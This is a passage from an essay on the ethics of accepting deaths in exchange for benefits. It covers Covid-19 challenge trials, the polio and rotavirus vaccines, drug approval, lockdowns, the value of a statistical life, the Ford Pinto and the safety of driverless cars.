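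The risk was uncertain, but early data from China suggested that the virus killed about 3 in 10,000 infected people in their twenties, and supporters compared this with the risk of donating a kidney. At that rate, a trial that infected 100 volunteers in their twenties would have about a 3% chance of at least one death. A vaccine that arrived even a few weeks sooner might save many thousands of lives. Any death would be foreseen but not intended, since the trial would work just as well if everyone recovered.

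Opponents doubted that anyone could give informed consent to being infected with a disease that was only months old and had unknown long-term effects and no reliable treatment. Results from people in their twenties might not apply to the elderly, who needed a vaccine most. Preparing the virus and finding a suitable dose would also take time, which reduced the expected benefit. Jeffrey Kahn and colleagues argued in 2020 that challenge trials were unethical for the time being, because the evidence didn't show that they would speed up vaccines enough to justify the risk.

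British researchers began their study in March 2021, after ordinary trials had already produced several vaccines, so it could not speed up the first vaccines as Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith had hoped. The researchers put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29 and monitored them, without testing a vaccine. Ben Killingley and colleagues reported in 2022 that 18 of the 34 people in the main analysis became infected. Most had mild or moderate symptoms, many temporarily lost some of their sense of smell, and none became seriously ill.

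This shows that a careful team could run the study without disaster, but it provides little evidence about the risk of death. Even if the virus had killed one in seven of the people it infected, there would have been about a 6% chance that all 18 survived. Natural infections in much larger numbers of young people gave far better evidence that the risk was low. The study also established a working dose and showed how the infection develops from the first day, which could help researchers prepare for later trials.

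### Whether consent can justify any risk

The fifth Nuremberg principle is clearly meant as a limit that consent can't lift, but its wording makes the limit depend on the size of the trial. If each volunteer has a 3 in 10,000 risk of dying, a trial that infects 100 people will probably kill nobody, while one that infects 10,000 has a 95% chance of killing at least one. Read literally, the principle could allow the small trial and forbid the large one, although the risk to each volunteer is the same. A limit on individual risk would avoid this problem, but there is no agreed figure.

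Ethics committees also accept higher risks when participants might benefit. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled the results of 170 early-stage cancer trials in children and found that the drugs killed about 2% of the children. About 10% responded to treatment, though a response isn't a cure. That death rate is some 70 times the estimated risk to Covid-19 volunteers, and most of the children were too young to consent for themselves. Committees accept it because cancer already threatens the children's lives. An upper limit therefore makes most sense for risks that bring the participant no medical benefit.

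Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, accept that research has such a limit. They discuss Beata Halassy, a virologist who treated her own breast cancer with viruses grown in her laboratory and then had trouble publishing the results. They think people should generally be free to experiment on themselves in private, but that research must meet stricter rules, partly because it depends on public trust. Their test considers how large the known risk is, whether anyone could reduce it or estimate it better first, and whether the likely benefits justify it. They conclude that Halassy's experiment passes this test, but they set no numerical limit on reasonable risk.

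One objection to any fixed limit is that adults may climb dangerous mountains or give a kidney to a stranger, and a research volunteer who understands the odds could do more good than a climber or a donor. But volunteers in early research often can't know the odds, because the researchers don't know them either. The men who took TGN1412 agreed to a risk that researchers had badly underestimated from animal studies. Researchers also gain from results while other people bear the danger, so a limit guards against their optimism. These reasons weaken as the evidence improves. If ten healthy people fully understood that an experiment had an even chance of killing each of them, and still volunteered because it would save a million others, the Code would forbid it. The remaining argument for forbidding it would be that doctors should not do something so likely to kill a healthy person, even a willing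 one.

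## Vaccines, drug approval and lockdowns: trading deaths across a population since 1955

A surgeon weighs the danger of an operation against its benefit to the same patient, but a vaccination programme helps one group and harms another, much smaller one. If a vaccine prevents a thousand deaths for every death it causes, most of the people it kills would probably have lived without it. Most recipients of routine vaccines are children, whose parents decide for them. Some vaccines also harm unvaccinated people who catch an infection from someone who was vaccinated.

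### Two polio vaccines that caused polio

In April 1955 the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, made from poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, left live virus in some batches. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine before the company recalled it on 27 April. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, about 120,000 doses contained live virus, which reached at least 220,000 people, including 100,000 household contacts of vaccinated children. The virus severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten.

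*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's history of the disaster, explains that several things went wrong at once. Cutter had changed a filter, one of its virus strains was unusually virulent, and its safety tests often missed live virus. The company followed the official guidelines, but these were too weak. City Journal's *Why new vaccines are scarce* reports that the foundation backing the vaccine had wanted every manufacturer to produce 11 batches in a row without live virus. The federal laboratory that oversaw vaccines didn't require this.

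The far larger number of lives saved by polio vaccines doesn't justify the ten deaths caused by Cutter's batches, because properly made vaccine gave the same protection without those deaths. Officials have to compare a risky product both with doing nothing and with the safest other way of getting the same benefit.

The oral vaccine, which largely replaced Salk's in the 1960s, carried a danger that careful manufacturing could not remove. It contained weakened live virus, which multiplied in the gut and often spread to other people, immunising them too, but occasionally paralysed someone. *Poliomyelitis Prevention in the United States*, written by advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the risk at one case of paralysis for every 2.4 million doses. Cutter's vaccine caused about a thousand times as many cases of paralysis per dose.

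The United States had 132 such cases between 1980 and 1995, 32 of them in people with immune disorders. Of the other 100 victims, 52 had recently taken the vaccine and 48 had caught the vaccine virus from someone else. The spread of this virus therefore protected some bystanders and paralysed others, all without their consent.

While polio was common, the oral vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused. But nobody has caught wild polio within the United States since 1979, and the vaccine caused 144 of the country's 152 paralytic cases between 1980 and 1998. If those 144 people died at the usual rate for paralytic polio, 2% to 10%, the vaccine killed three to 14 of them. Officials kept using it because travellers might bring wild polio back. By the mid-1990s, according to the CDC, Americans were more likely to get polio from the vaccine than from the wild virus. The country began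 switching to a killed-virus vaccine in 1997 and finished in 2000.

The United States could probably have switched from the oral polio vaccine to a killed one sooner. The FDA had licensed a stronger killed vaccine in 1987, and several European countries relied entirely on killed vaccines. American officials worried that parents would skip the extra injections, but vaccination rates didn't fall once the change began. The oral vaccine could spread from vaccinated people to others, but this didn't reliably protect people who refused vaccination, as an outbreak of wild polio in an Amish community showed in 1979. By the 1990s, an American child who took the oral vaccine ran a small risk mainly for other people's benefit, because an injection would have protected the child about as well.

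Poorer countries kept the oral vaccine because it is cheap, easy to give and better at stopping outbreaks. *Polio Epidemiology* cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that it prevented polio in more than 6.5 million children in a decade. But the measured rate of paralysis did not include the risk that, where few people are immune, the weakened virus can circulate long enough to become dangerous again. CDC's advisers wrote in 2000 that nobody had documented an outbreak from vaccine virus, and one began in Haiti and the Dominican Republic that same year. Such outbreaks continue, although *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports that they are becoming less common in Africa.

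### RotaShield

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. Some vaccinated infants then developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. A few cases had occurred in the trials, but *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* explains that researchers hadn't designed those trials to measure this risk. After 15 reports, American officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in October. By then there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

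The vaccine caused about one obstruction in every 10,000 infants. In the United States, with around four million births a year, that would mean 400 cases annually. Rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 children a year there. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, call the American withdrawal prudent. That judgement is less obvious if only deaths count, because doctors can usually treat the obstruction. If 1% of the 400 infants died, the vaccine would have killed four children a year while preventing most of the deaths from rotavirus. But American hospitals could also treat severe diarrhoea, so many parents might reasonably have refused to risk bowel surgery for a healthy baby.

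In Africa and Asia, rotavirus was killing about 500,000 children a year. Suppose that 100 million infants there had received RotaShield each year and 10,000 had developed a bowel obstruction. Even if all 10,000 had died, the vaccine would have saved more children than it killed as long as it prevented over 2% of the rotavirus deaths. American officials were deciding only for the United States, but few governments would want to give their children a vaccine that Americans had rejected as unsafe, and the manufacturer had stopped selling it anyway.

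Bhan and Green's suggestion that failing to test and use RotaShield in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths is probably too high. Rotavirus vaccines work less well in poor countries, and by July 2011, five years after the FDA licensed the first replacement, no low-income country had adopted one. Cost and weak health services would have limited the use of RotaShield too. Even a tenth of the deaths they suggest, though, would be hundreds of thousands of children.

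Researchers tested the two replacements, RotaTeq and Rotarix, on more than 60,000 infants each and found no increased risk of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction. Wider use revealed one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, but health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were larger. In *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, Clark, Tate and colleagues (2019) modelled the vaccines' use in 135 low- and middle-income countries. They estimated that vaccinating the children born in one year could prevent about 74,000 deaths from rotavirus and cause 201 from intussusception, or 369 deaths prevented for each one caused. On pessimistic assumptions about access to hospitals, the ratio fell to 168.

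WHO has recommended dropping the age limits for rotavirus vaccine where the disease kills many children. The limits reduced the number of bowel obstructions the vaccine caused, but an earlier model suggested that vaccinating older infants as well would prevent 154 deaths for each extra one it caused. WHO therefore knowingly accepted more deaths from the vaccine. Its decision is easier to defend than the late use of oral polio vaccine in America, because rotavirus vaccine mainly protects the child who takes it, so each child's chances of survival improve. The philosopher Johann Frick uses an imaginary mass vaccination to ask whether that is a good enough answer to a child who dies.

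### Two errors in drug approval

Regulators can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying or rejecting a beneficial one. The victims of delay are much harder to see. If a drug that would save 5,000 people a year arrives two years late, 10,000 people die whom it would have saved. Their death certificates list only the disease, and because the drug would have saved some patients and not others, no family can know that it would have saved their relative. A harmful drug leaves victims whom doctors can examine and journalists can interview, like the thousands of babies born with damaged limbs around 1960 after their mothers took thalidomide. The FDA became famous for keeping thalidomide off the American market. Patients can also make the harm of delay visible, as AIDS activists did when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs.

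Many economists argue that this imbalance makes regulators too cautious, since officials get blamed for a bad drug but seldom for a late one. They often cite beta blockers, heart drugs that reached Europe before the United States. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that they could save about 10,000 Americans a year after heart attacks. But practolol, a beta blocker that had shown encouraging results in a 1975 trial, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Strong evidence for another beta blocker, timolol, appeared in 1981, and the FDA approved it for heart attack survivors that year. The delay may well have led to deaths, but Wardell's figure holds only if regulators could have known which beta blocker to trust.

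Regulators have also been too lenient. In the 1980s the FDA approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors gave them to heart attack survivors in the hope of preventing sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 7.7% of the patients taking the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those taking the placebo. Before the trial, deaths caused by the drugs also went almost unnoticed, because heart patients often die suddenly anyway. Approving a bad drug therefore doesn't always cause a scandal that leads to the mistake being corrected.

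A 1992 law provides a better test, because it let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff to review drugs faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. This supports the critics of caution, though it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Faster review can also be less careful. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times more likely than others to have serious safety problems later.

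The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. The FDA typically accepts a 2.5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, they got 24% to 28%, roughly ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, they got 1.2% to 1.5%, which makes the usual standard slightly too lax. The claim that regulators are too cautious is therefore plausible for deadly diseases without good treatments, but too broad if applied to all diseases.

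### The AstraZeneca suspensions of 2021

In March 2021 doctors in several European countries reported unusual blood clots in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The patients were also short of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March. Three days later the European Medicines Agency announced that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Most countries resumed vaccination, but many soon restricted the vaccine to older people. By the end of March, Britain had recorded 79 cases and 19 deaths after 20 million doses, or about one death per million doses.

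The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, compared the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. All the figures are per 100,000 people:

| Age | Serious harm from clots | Admissions prevented, infection rate of March 2021 | Admissions prevented, rate of the winter peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
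| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for each case of serious harm it caused, even when infections were low. For people in their twenties, the risk slightly exceeded the benefit in March, although the vaccine would clearly have been worthwhile at the winter peak. Young people who accepted it in March would have taken the risk partly to avoid infecting others. Britain didn't have to ask them to do this, because it had other vaccines, which it offered to people under 30 from April and to those under 40 from May.

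Suspending the vaccine for everyone was much harder to justify. If the benefit builds up evenly over the 16 weeks, a week's delay leads to about 0.9 more admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties, more than four times the harm from clots. The delay also only postpones the clots if the same people get the vaccine later. Defenders of the suspensions could reply that nobody knew the rate of clotting yet, and that ignoring the reports might have damaged trust in all vaccines. Polls later that month found that most people in Germany, France and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe, but it's unclear from the polls whether the suspensions or the clots caused this.

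### Compensation without fault

By April, British officials could make the usual case for accepting some deaths from a vaccine. They had measured how often it killed people and had good evidence that it had a much larger benefit for those offered it. They were also monitoring new cases and could restrict or withdraw the vaccine if the balance changed. The same reasoning can require officials to stop a vaccination program. In 1976 the United States halted a swine flu vaccine after more than 40 million people had received it, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder. CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* puts the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people. The expected epidemic never came, so the vaccine had almost no benefit to justify even this small risk.

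These conditions may justify the programme, but they don't help the people it harms. D'Alembert had wanted compensation for families who lost someone to inoculation, and many countries now provide it for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. The main moral argument for compensation is that a few unlucky people shouldn't bear the whole burden of a programme that benefits everyone. This argument is strongest when the state compels people to take the risk. A German federal court ruled in 1953 that people injured by compulsory smallpox vaccination deserved compensation because they had made a sacrifice for the public good, and a national scheme followed in 1961.

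The American scheme also protects the supply of vaccines. The jury in the Cutter case found that the company had not been negligent but still had to pay, because it had implicitly promised a safe product. Treanor agrees with Offit that this precedent eventually came close to destroying the American vaccine industry. Congress responded in 1986 with a programme that pays for injuries out of a small tax on each dose. Families must show that a vaccine probably caused the injury, or that a listed injury appeared within a set time. People who caught polio from someone else's oral vaccine can also claim, which matters because they never accepted the risk.

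Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits may make them less careful. American families can still sue over faulty manufacturing after going through the programme, but in 2011 the Supreme Court barred claims that a company should have designed a safer vaccine. That was the obvious claim to make against oral polio vaccine once a good killed vaccine existed, so under these rules regulators have to press manufacturers to switch. Payments can also fall far short of the loss. Britain offered £120,000 for a death or severe injury from AstraZeneca's vaccine, and survivors qualified only if officials judged them at least 60% disabled.

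### Lockdowns and livelihoods

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments closed schools and businesses and ordered people to stay at home. This mainly protected the old, who were in much more danger from the virus, while the young lost schooling, work and company. *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* (Bognar, 2024) describes the response of spring 2020 as a massive redistribution of risk from the old to the young.

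Economists usually value both sides of this choice in money. If workers demand an extra $900 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $900 × 10,000, or $9 million. Preventing 100,000 deaths would then be worth $900 billion, which a government could compare with the cost of a lockdown. The method adds up everybody's gains and losses, so enough small losses can outweigh a death.

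The philosophers Stephen John and Emma Curran object to this feature and defend a contractualist approach, which compares the complaints of individuals. They imagine a coffee chain proving that its customers' combined frustration at missing their morning coffee is just large enough to tip the balance against a lockdown. They think missing coffee is too trivial to count against a risk of death, however many people miss it. But they allow numbers to matter when the harms are closer in size. Severe depression or a ruined education could count against a risk of death, and if enough young people faced such harms, a looser policy might be right.

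Bognar argues that contractualism has difficulty with small harms that recur. Suppose an old person who dies loses 5 units of wellbeing, while a young person under lockdown loses 0.1 units a year for 49 years, and both face the same probability of harm. Each yearly loss is a fiftieth of the loss from death, so it seems too small to count, but together the yearly losses come to 4.9 units. If contractualists ignore them, they impose nearly the same burden as death on a larger number of people. Counting them would let many small harms outweigh deaths, which is what contractualists objected to in the economists' method.

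The contractualist can give a fairly good reply by judging each person's complaint by the total effect on that person's life. A loss of 4.9 is then serious, and nobody has to add one person's missed coffee to another's. Bognar points out that contractualists already accept adding up harms within a single life. But this means they can no longer dismiss any kind of loss as trivial by nature, since even missing coffee might count if it went on long enough.

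Bognar also objects on grounds of freedom. John and Curran argue that in a pandemic everyone is a potential danger to everyone else, so a strict lockdown is the starting point and people must justify relaxing it. Bognar replies that this would also make lockdown the starting point for every outbreak of the common cold. Contractualists can say that people would quickly agree to lift such a lockdown, but to explain why, they have to weigh its harms against its benefits, much as economists do. Bognar prefers to start from the least restrictive policy and make governments justify each further restriction. That is the right burden of proof for a cold, but with a new and fast-spreading virus, many people can die while governments wait for proof.

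Governments in early 2020 had much weaker evidence about lockdowns than regulators normally have about vaccines, and researchers still disagree about how many lives the measures saved. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* that the measures had saved about three million lives in 11 countries by early May. In their model, nearly all of the fall in infections came from government measures, although many people would have stayed at home anyway. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022) reviewed other studies and concluded that lockdowns had reduced Covid-19 deaths by only 0.2% on average, but critics disputed their choice of studies.

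The harms were uncertain too. Pirkis, John and colleagues (2021) found no general increase in suicides in the first months of the pandemic across 21 mostly rich countries, though many people had feared one. A government might have to wait decades to learn how much missed schooling had reduced children's earnings or health, although it could see within weeks whether infections were falling and could lift a lockdown quickly.

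## Road deaths, from accident law to driverless cars, 1968 to 2026

Road planners have much better figures than the officials who ordered lockdowns had. They can estimate how many deaths a crash barrier will prevent and what it will cost. To compare the two, most use the value of a statistical life, which economists also applied to the pandemic.

### From valuing lives to valuing risks

Economists used to value a life mainly by the earnings lost when someone died, which made a retired person's life worth almost nothing. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, traces the modern approach to American military planning some twenty years before the term appeared. In one early attempt, a researcher named Carlson estimated the value of a pilot's life from what the Air Force was already willing to pay to save pilots. According to Conversable Economist's *The origins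 of the value of a statistical life concept* (2014), the Air Force expected to spend $80 million designing an ejection system. Carlson assumed the system would save one to three lives a year and calculated that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on the assumptions.

Carlson's figures measured what the Air Force would pay, which might differ from what the pilots wanted. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling proposed asking the people at risk. In his essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", he observed that the public will send money to save one sick girl but hardly reacts to news that worse hospitals will cause a few more deaths. Schelling asked what people would pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely, rather than trying to price the girl's life. People make that decision whenever they buy a safer car or take a dangerous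 job.

Suppose 100,000 people use a road, and a barrier would cut each person's yearly risk of dying there from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. On average, it would prevent one death a year. If each user would pay $142 a year for the barrier, together they would pay $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life. This figure reflects what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what one person would accept to die or could pay to save their own life.

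The general formula assumes that people value money only while they are alive. Let *p* be someone's risk of dying, *w* their wealth, and *u*(*w*) how much they value being alive with that wealth. They would pay an amount *x* for a small cut in risk *d* if it leaves them no worse off:

(1 − *p* + *d*) × *u*(*w* − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*)

For small changes, this gives

*x* ÷ *d* ≈ *u*(*w*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)],

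where *u*′(*w*) is the value of one more dollar. The ratio on the left is the value of a statistical life. It is higher for rich people, who miss a dollar less, and for people in great danger, who may not live to spend it.

The current American value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets out the method, and the department updates the figure for changes in prices and incomes. At the current value, planners should build the barrier if it costs $10 million a year. If it costs $20 million a year, they should look for a better use of the money, unless the barrier also prevents enough injuries to make up the difference.

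The department's figure comes mostly from studies of how much more employers pay for dangerous work. These studies can mislead, because workers may accept little extra pay for danger if they are poor, don't know the risks or have no safer job to go to. The department also applies one value to everybody, although the formula implies that rich people would pay more. This departure from the theory is sensible, since most people would think it unfair to put better barriers on roads that rich people use, but it means the official figure already combines people's preferences with a judgement about fairness.

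### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome criticized the method in *Trying to value a life* (1978). Suppose a new road will kill exactly one of a million residents. While nobody knows who it will be, each resident faces a 1-in-a-million risk and might accept $14.20 to bear it, so the road passes the test if its other benefits exceed $14.2 million. If officials then learn who will die, no amount of money would persuade that person to accept certain death, so the same road fails however large its benefits, even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. Broome concluded that the finite price came only from ignorance, and that a government that knows somebody will die shouldn't put a lower value on the death just because it doesn't know who that person is.

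Several economists replied the following year, among them Michael Jones-Lee, James Buchanan and Roger Faith. The obvious defence is that people really do have to choose how to travel and where to work without knowing whether they will be the one who dies, so a government that respects those choices has to use the same odds. A resident who would accept $14.20 for the risk has no reason to want officials to reject the road on their behalf.

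Broome's test also fails when someone will die whichever choice officials make. Without the new road, an ambulance might arrive too late for some other resident. If officials knew both names, neither person would accept any sum in return for dying, so the test would forbid both building the road and not building it. Learning the names therefore doesn't lead to a better decision, though it does support Broome's narrower point that $14.2 million doesn't measure what the person who dies loses.

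His objection has more force when officials could easily find out more than the average risk. They might know, for example, that the victim will be one of the 50 people who live beside a dangerous junction, but not which one. Each of the 50 faces a 1-in-50 risk, for which they would demand an enormous sum, and averaging the risk over a million residents hides this. The theory also requires only that the people who gain could compensate those at risk, and in practice governments seldom pay anyone for living near a road. Banzhaf writes that Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of valuing lives by valuing risks instead, but only made it worse. That criticism is fair when a few people bear most of the risk, but too harsh when the risk is small and evenly shared.

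### What the Ford Pinto memo was about

The best-known attempt to price deaths on the road concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car launched in 1970 whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published a Ford memo with these figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by burning | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
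| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit of the fix** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the fix** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that Ford wrote its well-known memo on the costs and benefits of preventing fuel fires to persuade the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to drop a proposed rule. The memo dealt with fuel leaking when cars rolled over, and it covered a year's production of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. Its figure of $200,000 for each death came from the regulator. The memo did not cover collisions from behind or estimate what Ford would pay in court, so the popular account is wrong that Ford worked out it would be cheaper to pay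 the Pinto's burn victims than to spend $11 a car on making it safe.

*Mother Jones* also put the Pinto's death toll at 500 or more, while NHTSA found 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions between 1970 and 1977. Schwartz found that the Pinto was about as deadly overall as other small cars. But it made up about 2% of the cars on the road and accounted for 4% of the deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, the danger that made it notorious.

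Part of the case against Ford survives these corrections. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway and caught fire when another car hit it. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Jurors heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel tank's weakness before the car went on sale, and that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank in collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeal court upheld the verdict in 1981.

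Judge Learned Hand's famous American test of negligence requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. In a passage that Keating quotes, Calabresi, the legal scholar who invented the evil deity example, asks why this test doesn't assume the same kind of calculation that people condemned Ford for making.

One answer is that the calculation valued each life too low. Its figure of $200,000 is about $1.5 million in today's money, roughly a tenth of the current official value. It was low because the regulator at the time counted mainly lost earnings and other financial costs. After subtracting the savings from fewer injuries and burned vehicles, the fix in the memo would have cost about $690,000 for each death prevented, or $5 million in today's money, so a regulator using Schelling's method and today's official value would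 have required it.

The same seems true of the Pinto itself. Protecting the roughly 1.5 million cars that Ford recalled in 1978 would have cost about $23 million at $15.30 each, or some $190 million today. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, the fix would be worth its cost if it prevented 14 deaths, about half of NHTSA's count. So a company could put a reasonable price on risk and still decide to fix the tank.

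But Ford's conduct would be objectionable even if the fix had narrowly failed this test. The official value is supposed to reflect what informed people would pay for safety. Pinto buyers didn't know about the crash tests, and many might gladly have paid $15 more if they had. A seller who conceals a weakness can't claim that customers preferred the cheaper car, and Grimshaw was a passenger who hadn't bought one. When a regulator rejects a safety rule because it costs too much, people can at least see the reasoning and argue with it.

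Manufacturers still don't have to make every possible improvement. Cars could always be made heavier, slower and more expensive, and nobody calls a small car defective merely because a large one is safer. Juries seem to be stricter. Keating quotes Schwartz's report that lawyers learn almost never to argue that a company kept a dangerous feature because removing it would have cost too much, since the company would probably lose and might have to pay punitive damages as well. If juries punish companies for weighing cost against safety at all, companies have a reason not to write their calculations down, which makes it harder to check whether they valued lives properly.

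### Norcross and the speed limit

Governments also allow deaths for convenience when they set speed limits. The philosopher Alastair Norcross used this in 1997 and 1998 to attack the common belief that it is wrong to let one person die to spare any number of people a headache. Lower speed limits would save lives, and the main reason for not lowering them is that many drivers would each lose a little time. Norcross argued that if those small losses can outweigh deaths, then enough headaches can outweigh a death too. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain how driving is different.

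A good reply is that the person left to die gets nothing from other people's relief, whereas most people who die on the roads also benefited from fast travel. Before anyone knows who will crash, a higher speed limit might be in everyone's interest. The equivalent for headaches would be a million people each taking a pill that cures a headache but has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing them. Most people would allow that, and many take similar risks when they drive to a pharmacy. Norcross can answer that the pill and the original case have the same result, one death and a million cured headaches. This is Broome's puzzle again, and again it matters that each pill taker had a reason to accept the risk, while the person left to die never did.

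This reply depends on the higher limit being worth the risk to each driver, and sometimes it isn't. In 1987 Congress let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone estimated in 2004 that in states that raised it, average speeds on these roads rose by about 2.5 miles per hour and the death rate rose by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. Someone who dies with 40 years left loses about 350,000 hours, so drivers as a group lost more time than they gained. Valued at average wages, the time saved was worth $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, or about $3 million today, which is far below the official value of a statistical life.

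People who reject Norcross's conclusion could therefore say that some speed limits are too high. In 1997 Sweden adopted a policy called Vision Zero, which holds that nobody should trade life and health for other benefits of the road system. Its planners set limits according to what the human body can survive, for example by keeping cars slow where they mix with pedestrians. But some people will die under a limit of 20 miles per hour who would have lived under a limit of 10, so Norcross can repeat the argument for each lower limit until no driving is allowed.

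At some point, though, the loss to each person stops being small. Adding three hours to a daily commute is far worse than a headache, and a ban on cars would leave some people unable to work or reach a hospital. Opponents of Norcross can defend moderate limits by comparing these serious individual losses with a small individual risk of death. But if the last few miles per hour save drivers only a minute or two, opponents must either accept that many trivial benefits can outweigh a death or support a lower limit.

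None of these replies works well for pedestrians and children, who don't drive. This is a reason to set much lower speed limits in towns than on motorways, as most countries do.

### Releasing imperfect driverless cars

Driverless cars could reduce deaths without making anyone travel more slowly. The question is how safe they have to be before companies can sell them. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It made the comparison in 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people would adopt the cars, how fast the technology would improve, and how much it would learn from being on the road.

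Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30. The difference was often hundreds of thousands of American lives, and in many of the 30-year comparisons it was more than half a million.

Most of this gain can't come directly from the 10% improvement. With 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars covering a quarter of all miles, a 10% reduction in deaths on those miles would save 40,000 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1,000 lives a year, or 10,000 in a decade. The totals are much larger because early release also lets people start switching sooner and, in many scenarios, lets the cars improve faster. Waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths if companies could learn nearly as much from simulations and supervised tests, or if early crashes frightened people away from the technology for years, a reaction the model's main comparison doesn't include.

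The policy also depends on being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. Kalra and Susan Paddock had shown in 2016 that this is very hard to establish from test driving alone. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles Americans drive. A company would need to drive about 275 million miles without any deaths to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than human drivers, and demonstrating a modest improvement would take billions of miles. A regulator must therefore either let the cars drive those miles to get direct evidence about deaths or rely on data from less serious crashes.

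The average human driver is also an odd standard for any particular person. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths but cover a small share of the miles. If that share is small enough to ignore, sober drivers have a death rate about 30% below average. A car only 10% safer than average would then be nearly 30% more dangerous than the average sober driver (0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.29). Releasing such cars early would save lives if they replaced drunk drivers, but it could increase deaths if mainly careful drivers switched.

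### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, now has far better results than the early-release policy required. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety data compare its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance:

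| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo's researchers took the human crash rates from police records in the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault. In the broad injury category, they also allow for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. They don't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

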